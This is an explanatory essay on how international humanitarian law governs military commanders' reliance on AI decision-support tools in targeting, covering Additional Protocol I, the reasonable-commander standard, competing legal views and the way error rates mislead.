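# When military commanders may rely on AI decision support in targeting

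## What does AI decision support do in targeting, and which rules bind the commander?

AI decision support in military targeting is software that uses artificial intelligence to sift intelligence, propose targets, suggest weapons or estimate civilian harm, while a person decides whether to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first decision support systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them around elaborate decision trees. Such tools follow fixed rules and always give the same output for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer tools learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can therefore handle messier material, such as drone video or intercepted calls, but users often can't tell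 how a tool got from input to output.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, took most of its present shape before AI decision support existed. Its main treaty on attacks, Additional Protocol I of 1977, does not mention software but still applies. In a 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets this law, took the existing rules as the starting point for military AI and welcomed states' support for applying them. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) adds that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. A commander who attacks because a program proposed the target is therefore legally responsible for the attack.

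### One target, four phases

Armed forces reach an attack through a sequence of decisions called the targeting cycle, which military doctrines divide differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several versions, including the US Air Force's and NATO's, into four phases. Commanders set the aims, staffs identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and feed back into one another.

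In an invented case, the enemy may be storing attack drones in a warehouse at the edge of a town. The first phase of targeting begins before anyone has noticed the building. A headquarters decides to stop the enemy's drone raids, and that aim determines what sort of target is worth finding. Software plays little part in this phase. Blanchard and Bruun judge AI support for such higher-order choices to be still mostly an aspiration, though a wargame run at the strategic level may shape the aims indirectly.

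Most of the software is used in the second phase. A model trained to recognise military vehicles scans satellite and drone images and flags three lorries beside the warehouse that resemble drone transporters. At this point the only evidence is their appearance. A fusion program then combines the image with other intelligence. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir that brings together data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Vision models detect and track objects, language-processing models search text for signs of where people are and what they intend, and users can set conditions that trigger an alert or ask questions in plain English. Much of this account relies on Palantir's own description, and they warn that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without further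 scrutiny. For the warehouse, the fused file might link the lorries to a burst of radio traffic and to a mobile phone that has also been detected at a known launch site.

Suppose the warehouse is now one of sixty candidates. The staff cannot study them all with equal care, so they use a tool to rank them. Blanchard and Bruun note that a tool for prioritising targets influences which of them the user sees and concentrates on. The staff may never take a second look at the warehouse if it ranks fifty-eighth, and if it ranks second, they will already expect it to matter when they review it.

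Tools can rank people as well as buildings. A program may mark a man as a possible fighter because his movements and contacts correlate with those of men already under suspicion, which is roughly how the Israeli system Lavender reportedly worked in Gaza. His movements and contacts, like the lorries, are proxy features, which are observable signs used to infer a status that no sensor can detect directly.

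Planners then match a weapon to the target, a task armed forces call weaponeering. The ICRC lists this among the steps where software might spare civilians, since a tool can recommend the means of attack that best avoid or reduce incidental harm. But the recommendations may be poor. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and IHL, for choosing the munition to destroy a given target. They cite a report in *The Intercept* whose headline described the advice in the advertisement as "worthless".

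This phase ends with an estimate of civilian harm. Software can map the power lines, clinics and water mains near the warehouse and gather open-source information about who lives nearby. It might estimate that no one will be inside at night because its data don't include a displaced family that moved into the upstairs office last week.

In the third phase, an aircraft goes out. Software helps to keep the target located, or to track a lorry that leaves, and it can show which weapons are available and suitable. When the target is a person, the software may use phone location data to alert an operator when he reaches a particular place. In the fourth phase, analysts compare images from before and after the strike, and software helps them assess the damage. An early mistake can go unnoticed even at this stage. If the analysts log the ruin as a destroyed drone store because the target file called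 it one, nobody will learn about the family, because the log will seem to confirm the original flag.

### Describing, predicting, recommending

These tasks rest on three functions. Software can describe what is in the data by filtering and flagging it ("three lorries of this type"), predict events or conditions ("the building will be empty at 02:00"), or recommend a target or course of action ("strike this site first, with this munition"). Blanchard and Bruun stress that a system may perform one or several of these functions.

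The distinction matters because a staff officer would check each kind of output differently. She can check a description against another image or with a second analyst. A prediction concerns something that has not happened yet, so she has to ask how often such predictions have come true in similar places. A recommendation is harder still to check because it combines descriptions and predictions with someone's earlier choice about what to value, such as how many points a target gains for military importance and how many it loses for being next to a school. The officer may be shown a target's rank without the points used to calculate it.

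Wood and colleagues similarly complain that people argue over "AI" when they should name the system and the task. A facial recognition tool and a platform that fuses radar with social media posts fail in different ways, so a criticism of one may not apply to the other. Wood and colleagues therefore separate processing intelligence from nominating targets. The point is fair, but the two overlap in the warehouse case, because a site with a flag, a fused file and a rank is already partway to being nominated.

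The word "support" may be misleading. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep it because it is in common use, but they point out that calling a tool "support" assumes it strengthens the human's role in the decision, which still has to be shown. In some of the cases they review, the tool appears to have weakened the human's role.

### How an autonomous weapon differs

Decision support differs from autonomous weapons, though public debate often conflates them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. According to the ICRC, its sensors pick up signals such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signature, the weapon compares them with a general "target profile", and a match triggers the attack. Some anti-missile defences on warships already work this way. An autonomous weapon need not contain any AI, and many air-defence systems run on simple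 rules.

Autonomous weapons and decision support tools differ in how an error leads to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian bus for a troop carrier, it fires unless something stops it. If a decision support tool makes the same mistake, it displays a wrong label on a screen, and Blanchard and Bruun observe that harm follows only if a person both accepts the label and acts on it. The safeguards for autonomous weapons are therefore limits set in advance (types of target, area, duration) and ways to intervene, while the main safeguard for decision support is users' ability to challenge, correct or disregard its output.

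A person can act on the error without noticing it, though. In the warehouse case, the commander accepts an estimate that omits the family upstairs, so the commander sees no claim about them to dispute.

The same system can sometimes serve as decision support and, within an hour, as an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun also describe how speed and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt) can gradually turn the operator into a passive approver, so that the tool in effect works as an autonomous weapon. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that the person made the decision. That depends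 largely on whether they had the time, information and authority to refuse.

### The rules in the Protocol

Additional Protocol I sets out the rules on attacks in Articles 48 to 58. It defines an "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so the rules also apply to defensive strikes.

Under Article 48's rule of distinction, parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse full of drones easily meets both conditions, but one that held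 drones in March and holds flour in June probably does not. When an AI system flags a target, the age of the data it used therefore matters as much as the flag.

Two presumptions apply when there is doubt about a target. Under Article 50(1), a person whose civilian status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, so when a tool expresses its uncertainty about a person or building as a score of 0.8, the treaty provides no threshold to compare it with.

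Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a method or means of combat that cannot be so directed or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Article 51(5)(a) also bars an attacker from bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town as though they were one. This rule is relevant to software that groups nearby detections into a single box on a map.

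Even when the target is lawful, the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must assess both the expected harm and the anticipated advantage when deciding whether to attack. A program can help estimate the harm, but it does not settle whether that harm is excessive, because the treaty gives no formula for weighing a number of civilian lives against a number of drones.

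Article 57 turns these prohibitions into duties, and it is the article that matters most to anyone reading a machine's output. It first imposes a general duty of constant care to spare civilians. It then sets duties for "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes planning staff as well as the commander who gives the order. They must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military and that the Protocol does not forbid attacking it. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm, and they must refrain from any attack that they may expect to be disproportionate.

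The commander's duties continue after the order. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or enjoys special protection, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. If the drone camera shows washing on a line outside the upstairs office, an approval given an hour earlier no longer settles whether the attack may go ahead. The commander must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit, and, where several targets would yield a similar military advantage, choose the one that endangers civilians least. If a tool ranks targets by military value alone, attacking its top entry may breach this last duty.

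Even a good decision-support tool cannot make an unlawful method of targeting lawful. The ICRC stresses that where the underlying policy breaches IHL, decision support will reproduce the breach faster and on a larger scale.

### What "feasible" means

Much depends on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. The text followed four years of negotiation that Kosirnik (1997), in *The 1977 Protocols*, calls arduous. The ICRC's 1973 draft offered states two versions of the duty to verify, under which planners would have had to either ensure that a target was a military objective or take all reasonable steps to ensure it. The conference settled on "everything feasible", which does not require a guarantee. The word "reasonable" remains in Article 57(4), which covers operations at sea and in the air.

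Several states formally recorded how they interpret "feasible", and in 1980 a treaty protocol on incendiary weapons adopted much the same language. A precaution counts as feasible if an attacker could practicably take it in the circumstances of the moment, and those circumstances include both humanitarian and military considerations.

Under this definition, what is feasible depends on the situation. An army with a drone overhead and six hours to spare can feasibly watch the warehouse through a shift change, but a platoon taking fire from the warehouse roof cannot. A commander may not skip a check just because it is tedious, since the definition includes humanitarian as well as military considerations. Under the reasonable-commander standard, whether a particular check was feasible depends on what a competent commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time.

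### States outside the treaty

States adopted Protocol I on 8 June 1977, and it came into force on 7 December 1978, according to the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. Some of the heaviest users of military technology are not parties. The United States and Iran signed in 1977 but never ratified, and Israel never signed. The treaty itself therefore bound neither the United States nor Iran in their 2026 war, in which US forces used AI decision support.

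Customary law fills most of the gap. It arises from the general practice that states accept as law, and it binds them whether or not they have joined a treaty. Sandoz, in *Commentary*, warns against saying simply that the Protocols are customary or that they are not. The conference that produced them set out both to reaffirm existing law and to develop it. Any new rules it created bind only the parties, but every state must follow the rules that restate existing custom.

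The rules that matter for decision support are mainly customary law. The ICRC maintains a numbered database of rules it regards as customary, and Blanchard and Bruun draw on it for the rules that govern targeting. These include distinction (Rules 1 and 7), proportionality (Rule 14) and precautions in attack (Rules 15 to 19), such as the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend an attack. The database also includes the ban on indiscriminate attacks. It is the ICRC's reading of state practice and no state has signed it, but the United States accepts the core of these rules as binding.

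The presumptions in case of doubt are less settled. The US Department of Defense long held that custom contains no presumption of civilian status, but it revised its *Law of War Manual* in July 2023. American commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. American practice is now close to Articles 50(1) and 52(3), but how much information it takes to displace the presumption is still disputed, and that question matters most to a commander considering an AI-generated target nomination.

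### Trust, reliance and reliability

People use "trust", "reliance" and "reliability" almost interchangeably when they talk about these tools, which makes the law hard to apply. Trust is a person's confidence that a tool will perform the task at hand, whether or not the tool deserves it. Reliance is acting on the tool's output. Reliability is a property of the tool, which Blanchard and Bruun define as functioning as intended for a given amount of time in a given environment.

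A car's navigation system shows the difference between trust, reliance and reliability. A driver whose system has twice misdirected her no longer trusts it, but she still relies on it in an unfamiliar city because she is late. Her neighbour trusts his completely but leaves it off on the way to work because he knows the road. The system itself may work very well on motorways and poorly on a housing estate built last year, so whether it is reliable depends on where it is used.

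Suppose a vehicle-recognition model performed well in tests over open desert, and a targeting cell now uses it in a wooded region full of farm machinery, where it is probably less reliable. An officer who remembers the desert results may trust it as much as before and approve a target it nominates. A colleague who has seen it mark two combine harvesters as rocket launchers does not trust it at all, but she has thirty nominations in the queue and her shift is about to end, so she approves the next one based only on the model's output. Both officers have relied on the model to the same degree, and an observer who saw only the approvals could not tell which of them had doubts.

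The Protocol's rules apply chiefly to reliance, because they govern what a commander does when verifying targets, choosing weapons, and launching or calling off attacks. Reliability matters because it bears on whether relying on the system was defensible. Trust is the least obviously relevant of the three, since no article requires a commander to feel confident in her equipment. But distrust often has a reason behind it, and a reason to distrust the system's label on a building may also be a reason to doubt that the building is a military objective. Article 52(3) and the duty to verify address that doubt.

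A commander with a nomination on the screen then faces two questions. The first is whether the acceptable degree of reliance varies with circumstances. Would an output that justifies firing a small guided missile at a vehicle in empty desert also justify dropping a large bomb on a building in a town, and does the answer change if a capable enemy shortens the time for checking or feeds the sensors false signals? The second is whether the law forbids the officer with the combine harvesters to use the tool if she does not trust it, or only requires her to find out more before she acts.

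## How far does the law let a commander rely on a machine's output?

IHL does not forbid a commander to use a machine's output when deciding on an attack. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) found that states seem to agree on this, based on their submissions to the UN talks on autonomous weapons and a November 2022 workshop of 27 legal experts in Stockholm. The talks concern weapons that fire by themselves, but the agreement also covers machine functions that inform and support human judgement, which is all decision support is meant to do. States also seem to agree that the law permits only limited reliance, but they have not agreed on where the limit lies.

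The commander remains legally responsible whatever the tool's output. If she acts on incorrect output, whether she has broken the law depends on how a court would judge her decision to trust it.

### The reasonable commander

The test comes largely from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which in 2003 convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose corps shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. According to the judgment, *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, a court must decide whether an attack was disproportionate by asking whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

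Because of the words "reasonable use", a commander who had drone footage open in another window and never looked at it can hardly plead that he didn't know what it showed. The same probably goes for a warning in the tool's manual that it performs badly at night, or a complaint from the analyst at the next desk that it keeps confusing tractors with launchers. Facts that came to light only after the attack, such as a lease that investigators found in the rubble, do not count.

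The law is right to exclude hindsight because a rule that judged attacks by their results could not guide commanders when they decide. It would also condemn careful commanders who were unlucky and clear reckless ones who were lucky. The principle is older than the ICTY. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of wanton devastation for his scorched-earth retreat through northern Norway, although he may have been wrong to think it necessary. By the same logic, neither a dead civilian nor a destroyed rocket launcher proves whether a commander was right to rely on a tool.

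The Galić judges applied the same approach to doubt about a target. An attacker may not strike a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. This rule still applies when the attacker has a poor view of the target. In July 1993 a sniper about 1,100 metres away killed Munira Zametica, a 48-year-old woman filling a bucket at a river. The judges reasoned that with good optics he could have seen that she looked like a civilian, and that without them he was reckless to disregard the possibility. A commander with an unexplained score on her screen is a little like the sniper without good optics, except that she has a tool's classification of the target as military. The question is how much weight she can give it.

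A committee that advised the ICTY prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia called a commander's duty to verify targets "high but not absolute". It said a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate intelligence, and must direct his forces to use the technical means available, though he and his aircrews keep some discretion over how. No judge tested this reasoning, because the committee recommended against any investigation. Relying on machines to identify targets was already ordinary in 1999. For part of the campaign, NATO aircraft flew no lower than 15,000 feet, where a pilot might be unable to verify a target with the naked eye. The committee accepted flying at this height because, with modern technology, NATO appeared to have distinguished targets effectively in the vast majority of cases.

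The committee added that if precautions work adequately in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures don't show that they are generally inadequate. This reasoning helps a commander whose tool has a documented record of working well.

What is reasonable can change within minutes. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge. A passenger train came into view while the bomb was in flight, and the person guiding it probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The aircraft then bombed the other end of the bridge through smoke and hit the train again. At least ten people died. The ICTY committee saw no basis for investigating the first bomb. The crew knew about the train before dropping the second, and the committee's members disagreed over whether dropping it was reckless. In the same way, a commander may reasonably rely on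 a tool's output but lose that justification minutes later, once a soldier or a second sensor has contradicted it.

A commander who carelessly relies on a tool's output may breach Article 57 without committing a war crime, though the commander's state would still be responsible for the breach. The ICTY judges held that attacking civilians is criminal when wilful, which includes recklessness but not mere negligence. For a disproportionate attack, the prosecution must prove that the attacker knew of the circumstances that gave rise to an expectation of excessive casualties.

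### The permissive view

In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) argues that the rules in Article 57 "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed" but leave open who or what completes it. Jensen sees no reason why software might not one day do this analysis as well as a person or better.

The treaty text gives Jensen some support, because it bans attacks on civilians and requires feasible precautions but never mentions human control. He quotes a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but "is not, and should not be, an end in itself". Jensen concludes that the law should require the best possible application of the rules, which may be better than humans can manage. This is a strong argument. If software counted the people in a building more accurately than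 any analyst could, a commander who insisted on using the analyst's count would put those people at greater risk just to follow a procedure.

Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so one could object that it requires people, not software, to do the analysis. Jensen replies that the phrase spreads responsibility widely. When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland complained that the wording might burden junior officers with duties that belong to higher ranks, but most delegations wanted a single provision to cover every situation, including close combat. On Jensen's reading, the duties fall on everyone who orders a system into battle, so a person remains accountable even if a machine did the analysis.

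The United States, in a 2019 working paper, and the United Kingdom, in a 2022 proposal, took similar positions in the UN talks. As Bruun and colleagues summarise their position, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not prevent a high degree of reliance on a machine's output, so long as decisions reflect human agency and people stay accountable. Human judgement may also come well before the attack if the technology and circumstances allow. A few states and experts go further and see no legal obstacle to software that computes elements of military advantage and civilian loss, or that identifies gaps in the information about a target.

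If the law lets a machine do the whole analysis, it presumably lets one do part of it for a person. But Jensen's argument is conditional. He accepts for the sake of argument that present technology lacks human-like judgement, and he insists that states must establish through legal review that a system can apply the rules before they field it. A commander would learn from him that no rule forbids her to believe a machine's target nomination, but not whether a particular nomination is reliable.

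### The restrictive view

The ICRC reaches a different conclusion from the same article. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes to oppose it, the organisation held that IHL requires context-specific judgements from the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Where those people use AI, including decision support, its "design and use must enable combatants to make these judgements". The ICRC objects to tools that make the judgement or leave the user unable to make it, not to AI tools as such.

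Several of the Protocol's terms seem to call for someone who can judge a situation, such as whether a soldier with his hands half raised is surrendering, or whether a building is making an "effective contribution to military action". Most of the experts at the Stockholm workshop, and perhaps all of them, agreed that engineers might be able to encode "doubt" in a weapon, but that the code should serve as a fail-safe, giving an extra reason to hold fire, and should not replace a human evaluation.

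Some states and the ICRC add an ethical argument from the Martens Clause, a passage in the Protocol that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. The clause is a weak basis for limiting reliance. The legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen cites, argues that a clause meant to protect people should favour whichever method protects them better.

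A more practical worry is that the software narrows the human's judgement while appearing to leave it intact. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine Israel's reported use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that the tools increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, which could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Taylor Woodcock, another legal scholar, calls the mechanism "choice architecture", meaning that the way a system presents options influences which one a person picks. A commander who sees three recommended strikes may weigh them carefully without considering an option the system left out, such as waiting a few days.

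Heather Roff and Richard Moyes made a similar distinction in a 2016 briefing for Article 36, a British campaign organisation named after the Protocol's provision on legal review. They argued that a person who simply presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without "cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control.

The narrowing argument depends partly on human behavior, particularly automation bias, so its strength varies with the tool and the headquarters. It could also rule out ordinary staff work, because intelligence staffs have always filtered what commanders see. A general in 1991 also chose from folders that somebody had put on his desk. If filtering alone were unlawful, every large army would have been breaking the law for a century. Supporters of the restrictive view need to show that software filters in a way that a commander cannot notice or undo.

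### Reliance on conditions

On a third view, whether a commander may rely on a tool depends on what she knows about it and how carefully she uses it. Bruun and colleagues report agreement that users of autonomous weapons need at least some knowledge of how the system works and how it will interact with its surroundings. Without that, they can't foresee what it will do or tell whether an attack will be lawful. States differ on how much knowledge the law requires and how far in advance users may decide whether an attack will be lawful. In a 2023 article, Vincent Boulanin and Dustin Lewis called the idea "responsible reliance" and argued that the people involved must also be able to rely on those who build and operate the tool, and on the policies of their own state.

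This view fits the case law best. Under the Galić test, a court considers what a person did with the information she had, and a tool's output is part of that information. Nothing in the test requires a court to ignore the output because a machine produced it, which counts against the more sweeping restrictive arguments. But a commander can make reasonable use of the output only if she knows roughly how reliable the tool is, such as whether it is right nine times in ten or five times in ten. Advocates of the permissive view give this requirement too little weight.

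A commander needs to know what the tool examines, where it has done well and badly, how old its data are and what it cannot detect. These are close to the questions she would ask about a human informant. She probably does not need to know how a neural network works, just as a pilot does not need to understand the mathematics of a guidance system.

The conditions are vague, though. A ministry could declare its officers "knowledgeable" after a half-day course, and no treaty requires a longer one. The conditions also don't settle a deeper disagreement about whether the present limits on reliance are technical or legal. Some participants at the workshop thought they were technical, which would mean that they will recede as the tools improve. If the limits are legal, even a flawless tool could not make certain decisions for a commander. The most defensible position seems to be that the limits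 are technical for questions of fact and legal for questions of value.

### Is a tool like a staff officer?

Commanders already act on claims they cannot check. When an intelligence officer tells a brigade commander that a warehouse holds attack drones, the commander has not been inside it, did not hear the intercepted call and may not speak the caller's language. The law expects commanders to rely on others in this way. The ICTY committee described a commander who sets up a system to gather and evaluate intelligence rather than doing all the work himself.

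Jensen borrows a case from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer reviews a target, and a superior assigns it to an F-16 pilot. Bad weather hides the target on the day of the attack. The pilot relies on the briefing, on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the weapon, and on the guidance system to steer it. He never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. Such attacks are routine, so a commander's inability to verify an output in person can't by itself make reliance unlawful.

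The comparison with a human analyst weakens when the commander has a question. If she asks an analyst how he knows, he may say that he is sure about the lorries but never saw the back of the building. He may even tell her this without being asked. Many tools give only a score. Some now produce an explanation in plain English, but even a fluent explanation may not describe how the tool reached its result.

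After three months with her staff, a commander may have learned that Major A is too quick to identify launchers and that Captain B speaks up only when he is certain, and she adjusts for this. A tool can in principle have a more thorough record than either officer, because engineers can test it on thousands of images, which they can't do with a person. But that record applies only to one version of the tool in one kind of place. A software update or a move to another valley may make the record out of date without any visible change on the screen.

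Headquarters that use the same model also repeat its errors. Suppose two analysts working separately each misjudge one building in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge the same building about one time in a hundred, so a second opinion is useful. If two headquarters run a model with the same error rate on the same images, both will misjudge the same tenth of the buildings. Their agreement adds no evidence, although a commander may mistake it for confirmation.

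Replacing an analyst with software also removes someone who has legal duties of his own. An analyst who helps to plan an attack is one of "those who plan", and the Tallinn Manual, an experts' restatement of the law on cyber warfare, holds that others too must take appropriate steps if they learn that a target is protected. A lieutenant who notices children's bicycles outside a supposed barracks must report them. Software has no such duty, and if it is not designed to detect bicycles, they will go unreported.

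Scale makes these problems worse. A cell that reviews twelve nominations in an eight-hour shift has forty minutes for each. If software raises the number to 120 and the staff stays the same, it has four minutes for each. The officers may be as diligent as before and still have no time for the questions that made relying on human staff reasonable. Volume also matters to an old legal dispute. In 2000 the ICTY's judges in the Kupreškić case suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might breach the law through their cumulative effect. The committee on the NATO bombing replied that a mere accumulation of lawful attacks could not amount to a crime. That disagreement would matter much more if a tool produced hundreds of borderline targets.

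### Why proportionality is harder to delegate

Engineers can in principle test how accurately a tool predicts the number of people in a building by comparing many of its predictions with the number actually there. No comparable test exists for a claim that six deaths would be "excessive".

The ICTY committee explained that the proportionality rule gives a clear answer in some cases. Nobody may bomb a refugee camp merely because people in it knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not protect an ammunition dump from attack. Between these extremes, the decision-maker has to compare unlike things. The committee listed questions that remain open even when everyone accepts the rule, including what value to give the military advantage and the civilian harm, what to count on each side, over what time and area to measure, and how much danger a commander must accept for his own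 troops to spare civilians. A human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably answer differently, and so might two commanders with different training. The committee proposed leaving the relative values to the "reasonable military commander".

For a program to output "proportionate", someone must have answered each of these questions before the attack, perhaps a contractor who chose the weights or the officers whose past approvals served as training data. Participants in the Stockholm workshop noted that users would have to be willing to put numbers on the values they assign. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, points out that a learning system needs precisely labelled examples, but terms like "excessive" may be vague by design, so the right labels barely exist.

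The military side of the comparison is also hard to automate. The value of destroying a drone store tonight depends on what the commander intends to do tomorrow. It may be considerable if her brigade attacks at dawn, but small if she has just decided to withdraw. She may not yet have told anyone about that decision or entered it into a database.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, sees decision support as the latest stage in an older habit of turning proportionality judgements into numbers. One example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a figure for expected civilian deaths above which a commander must seek higher approval. The value determines who must approve an attack, but an attack below it can still be unlawful. With a cut-off of five, an attack likely to kill four civilians to destroy one motorcycle is still disproportionate. Dorsey fears that officers will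 come to treat the figure as settling whether an attack is lawful, and that software will strengthen the temptation by producing figures faster.

Kurosaki disputes that this judgement must stay human, arguing that the reasonable-commander standard is not intrinsically tied to human commanders and that states could adapt it to machines. States may be able to do so, but they have not, and until they do a court would ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded. The committee's remark about clear cases does leave a useful role for software. A warning that an attack looks grossly excessive can prompt a commander to reconsider, and if the warning is wrong, she loses time or an opportunity. But if the software labels an attack proportionate, she may stop thinking about the question, and civilians are harmed if the label is wrong.

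### One strike, step by step

Suppose the commander now has the file on the warehouse and its three flagged lorries. The tool predicts that one person, a night watchman, will be inside at 02:00, and recommends a particular bomb. None of the writers above discusses this case, but their arguments imply roughly the following.

| Step | Kind | Permissive view | Restrictive view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
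| The lorries carry drones | Factual | Accept the label if the tool does at least as well as an analyst | Treat the label as evidence; a person resolves any doubt | Accept it if the staff know how the tool performs on such lorries in this area |
| The warehouse is a military objective | Factual and evaluative | The tool may apply the definition if it can do so correctly | A person applies the definition | The tool supplies facts; a person applies the definition |
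| One person will be inside at 02:00 | Predictive | Accept the forecast if the tool predicts at least as well as the staff | Treat it as evidence beside what people know of the town | Accept it if the staff know which data it uses and what they omit |
| The bomb will spare the houses opposite | Predictive | Accept the calculation | Use it to inform the choice of weapon | Accept it within the conditions of the tests |
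| The expected harm is not excessive | Evaluative | The tool may assess this if it can apply the rule | The commander decides | The tool supplies estimates; the commander decides |
| Nothing has changed since approval | Factual, until impact | The tool may monitor the site and call off the attack | The tool may warn; a person keeps watching | The tool may warn; the staff cover what it would miss |

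The views differ least on whether a commander may rely on a machine's estimate of a bomb's effects. Blast and fragments follow physical laws, engineers can test the calculation, and armies relied on such estimates long before machine learning. The views differ most on whether a commander may rely on a machine to judge if the expected harm is excessive. The permissive view on that question has little practical value at present, because nobody has shown that a tool can apply the proportionality rule.

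The lorries fall in between. All three views let the commander use the label, but they differ when the tool is only fairly confident. An advocate of the permissive view would ask whether an analyst would have been any surer. On the restrictive view, a person has to decide whether the remaining doubt triggers the presumption that protects civilians. On the conditional view, the staff have to find out how accurate this tool has been in practice when it was fairly confident.

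The forecast for 02:00 is the most dangerous line in the file because it is easy to mistake for a fact, and a displaced family is living upstairs. If patrols had reported all week that families were sheltering in empty buildings along that road, a reasonable commander would have asked whether the forecast took them into account. If it did not, relying on it would be hard to defend. But if nobody had reported anything, the staff had watched the building for two nights and seen no one, and the tool had a good record in similar towns, the attack might well have been lawful even though it killed the family.

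## How accurate must the output be, and what must be checked?

A commander who asks how reliable a tool is will often get a single figure, such as "99% accurate". That figure means little until she knows what it is a percentage of. It may be a percentage of the civilians the tool examined, the people it marked or everyone in the database, and these figures can differ widely for the same tool on the same day.

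### What "99% accurate" leaves out

In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 are fighters and lawful targets. A tool examines everyone, finds 90% of the fighters, and wrongly marks 1% of the civilians as fighters. Its supplier can truthfully claim that it is right about 99% of civilians.

| | Marked as fighters | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
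| Civilians | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| Total | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

The list has 27,800 names, and 9,800 of them (35%) belong to civilians. The 1% is the tool's false-positive rate, the share of all the civilians it examined whom it wrongly marked. The 35% is its false discovery rate, the share of the people it marked who are civilians. The two rates differ so much because the city has 49 civilians for every fighter, so wrongly marking 1% of the civilians adds more than half as many names to the list as correctly marking 90% of the fighters.

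Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The tool classifies 988,200 of the million people correctly, or 98.8%, but a tool that marked nobody would classify 98% correctly.

A reviewer then goes through the list and rejects half of the civilians on it and, by mistake, 5% of the fighters. That leaves 22,000 names, of which 4,900 (22%) are still civilians.

This system wrongly marks 1% of civilians, misclassifies 1.2% of all people and misses 10% of fighters. Civilians make up 35% of its first list and 22% of the reviewed list. Any of these figures could be called its error rate, so anyone who quotes one has to say which it is. A commander about to act on the list needs the false discovery rate after review, which is the share of people on the reviewed list who are civilians. She needs it for a population like the one in front of her, since the proportion of fighters varies from place to place.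 To cut the first list's 35% to 10% without losing any fighters, engineers would have to bring the false-positive rate down from 1% to about 0.2%. The supplier could then advertise 99.8% instead of 99%, a small change that would hide how much the list had improved.

### Where mistakes enter

The person who approves an AI system's output sees only the result of a series of earlier choices. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal scholar Renato Wolf (2025) divides target verification into stages and asks what can go wrong at each. Earlier legal writing concentrated on the person who approves the output, but Wolf looks mainly for checks that other people could make before that point.

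The first step is legal qualification, in which lawyers and commanders decide which class of people or objects they may attack, such as all active members of a certain armed group. Wolf found little sign that states use AI for this decision, but a mistake in it affects every later step. If a headquarters wrongly counts municipal clerks on the group's payroll as fighters, a perfect tool will identify every clerk as a fighter, and an accuracy test based on the same definition will count each identification as correct.

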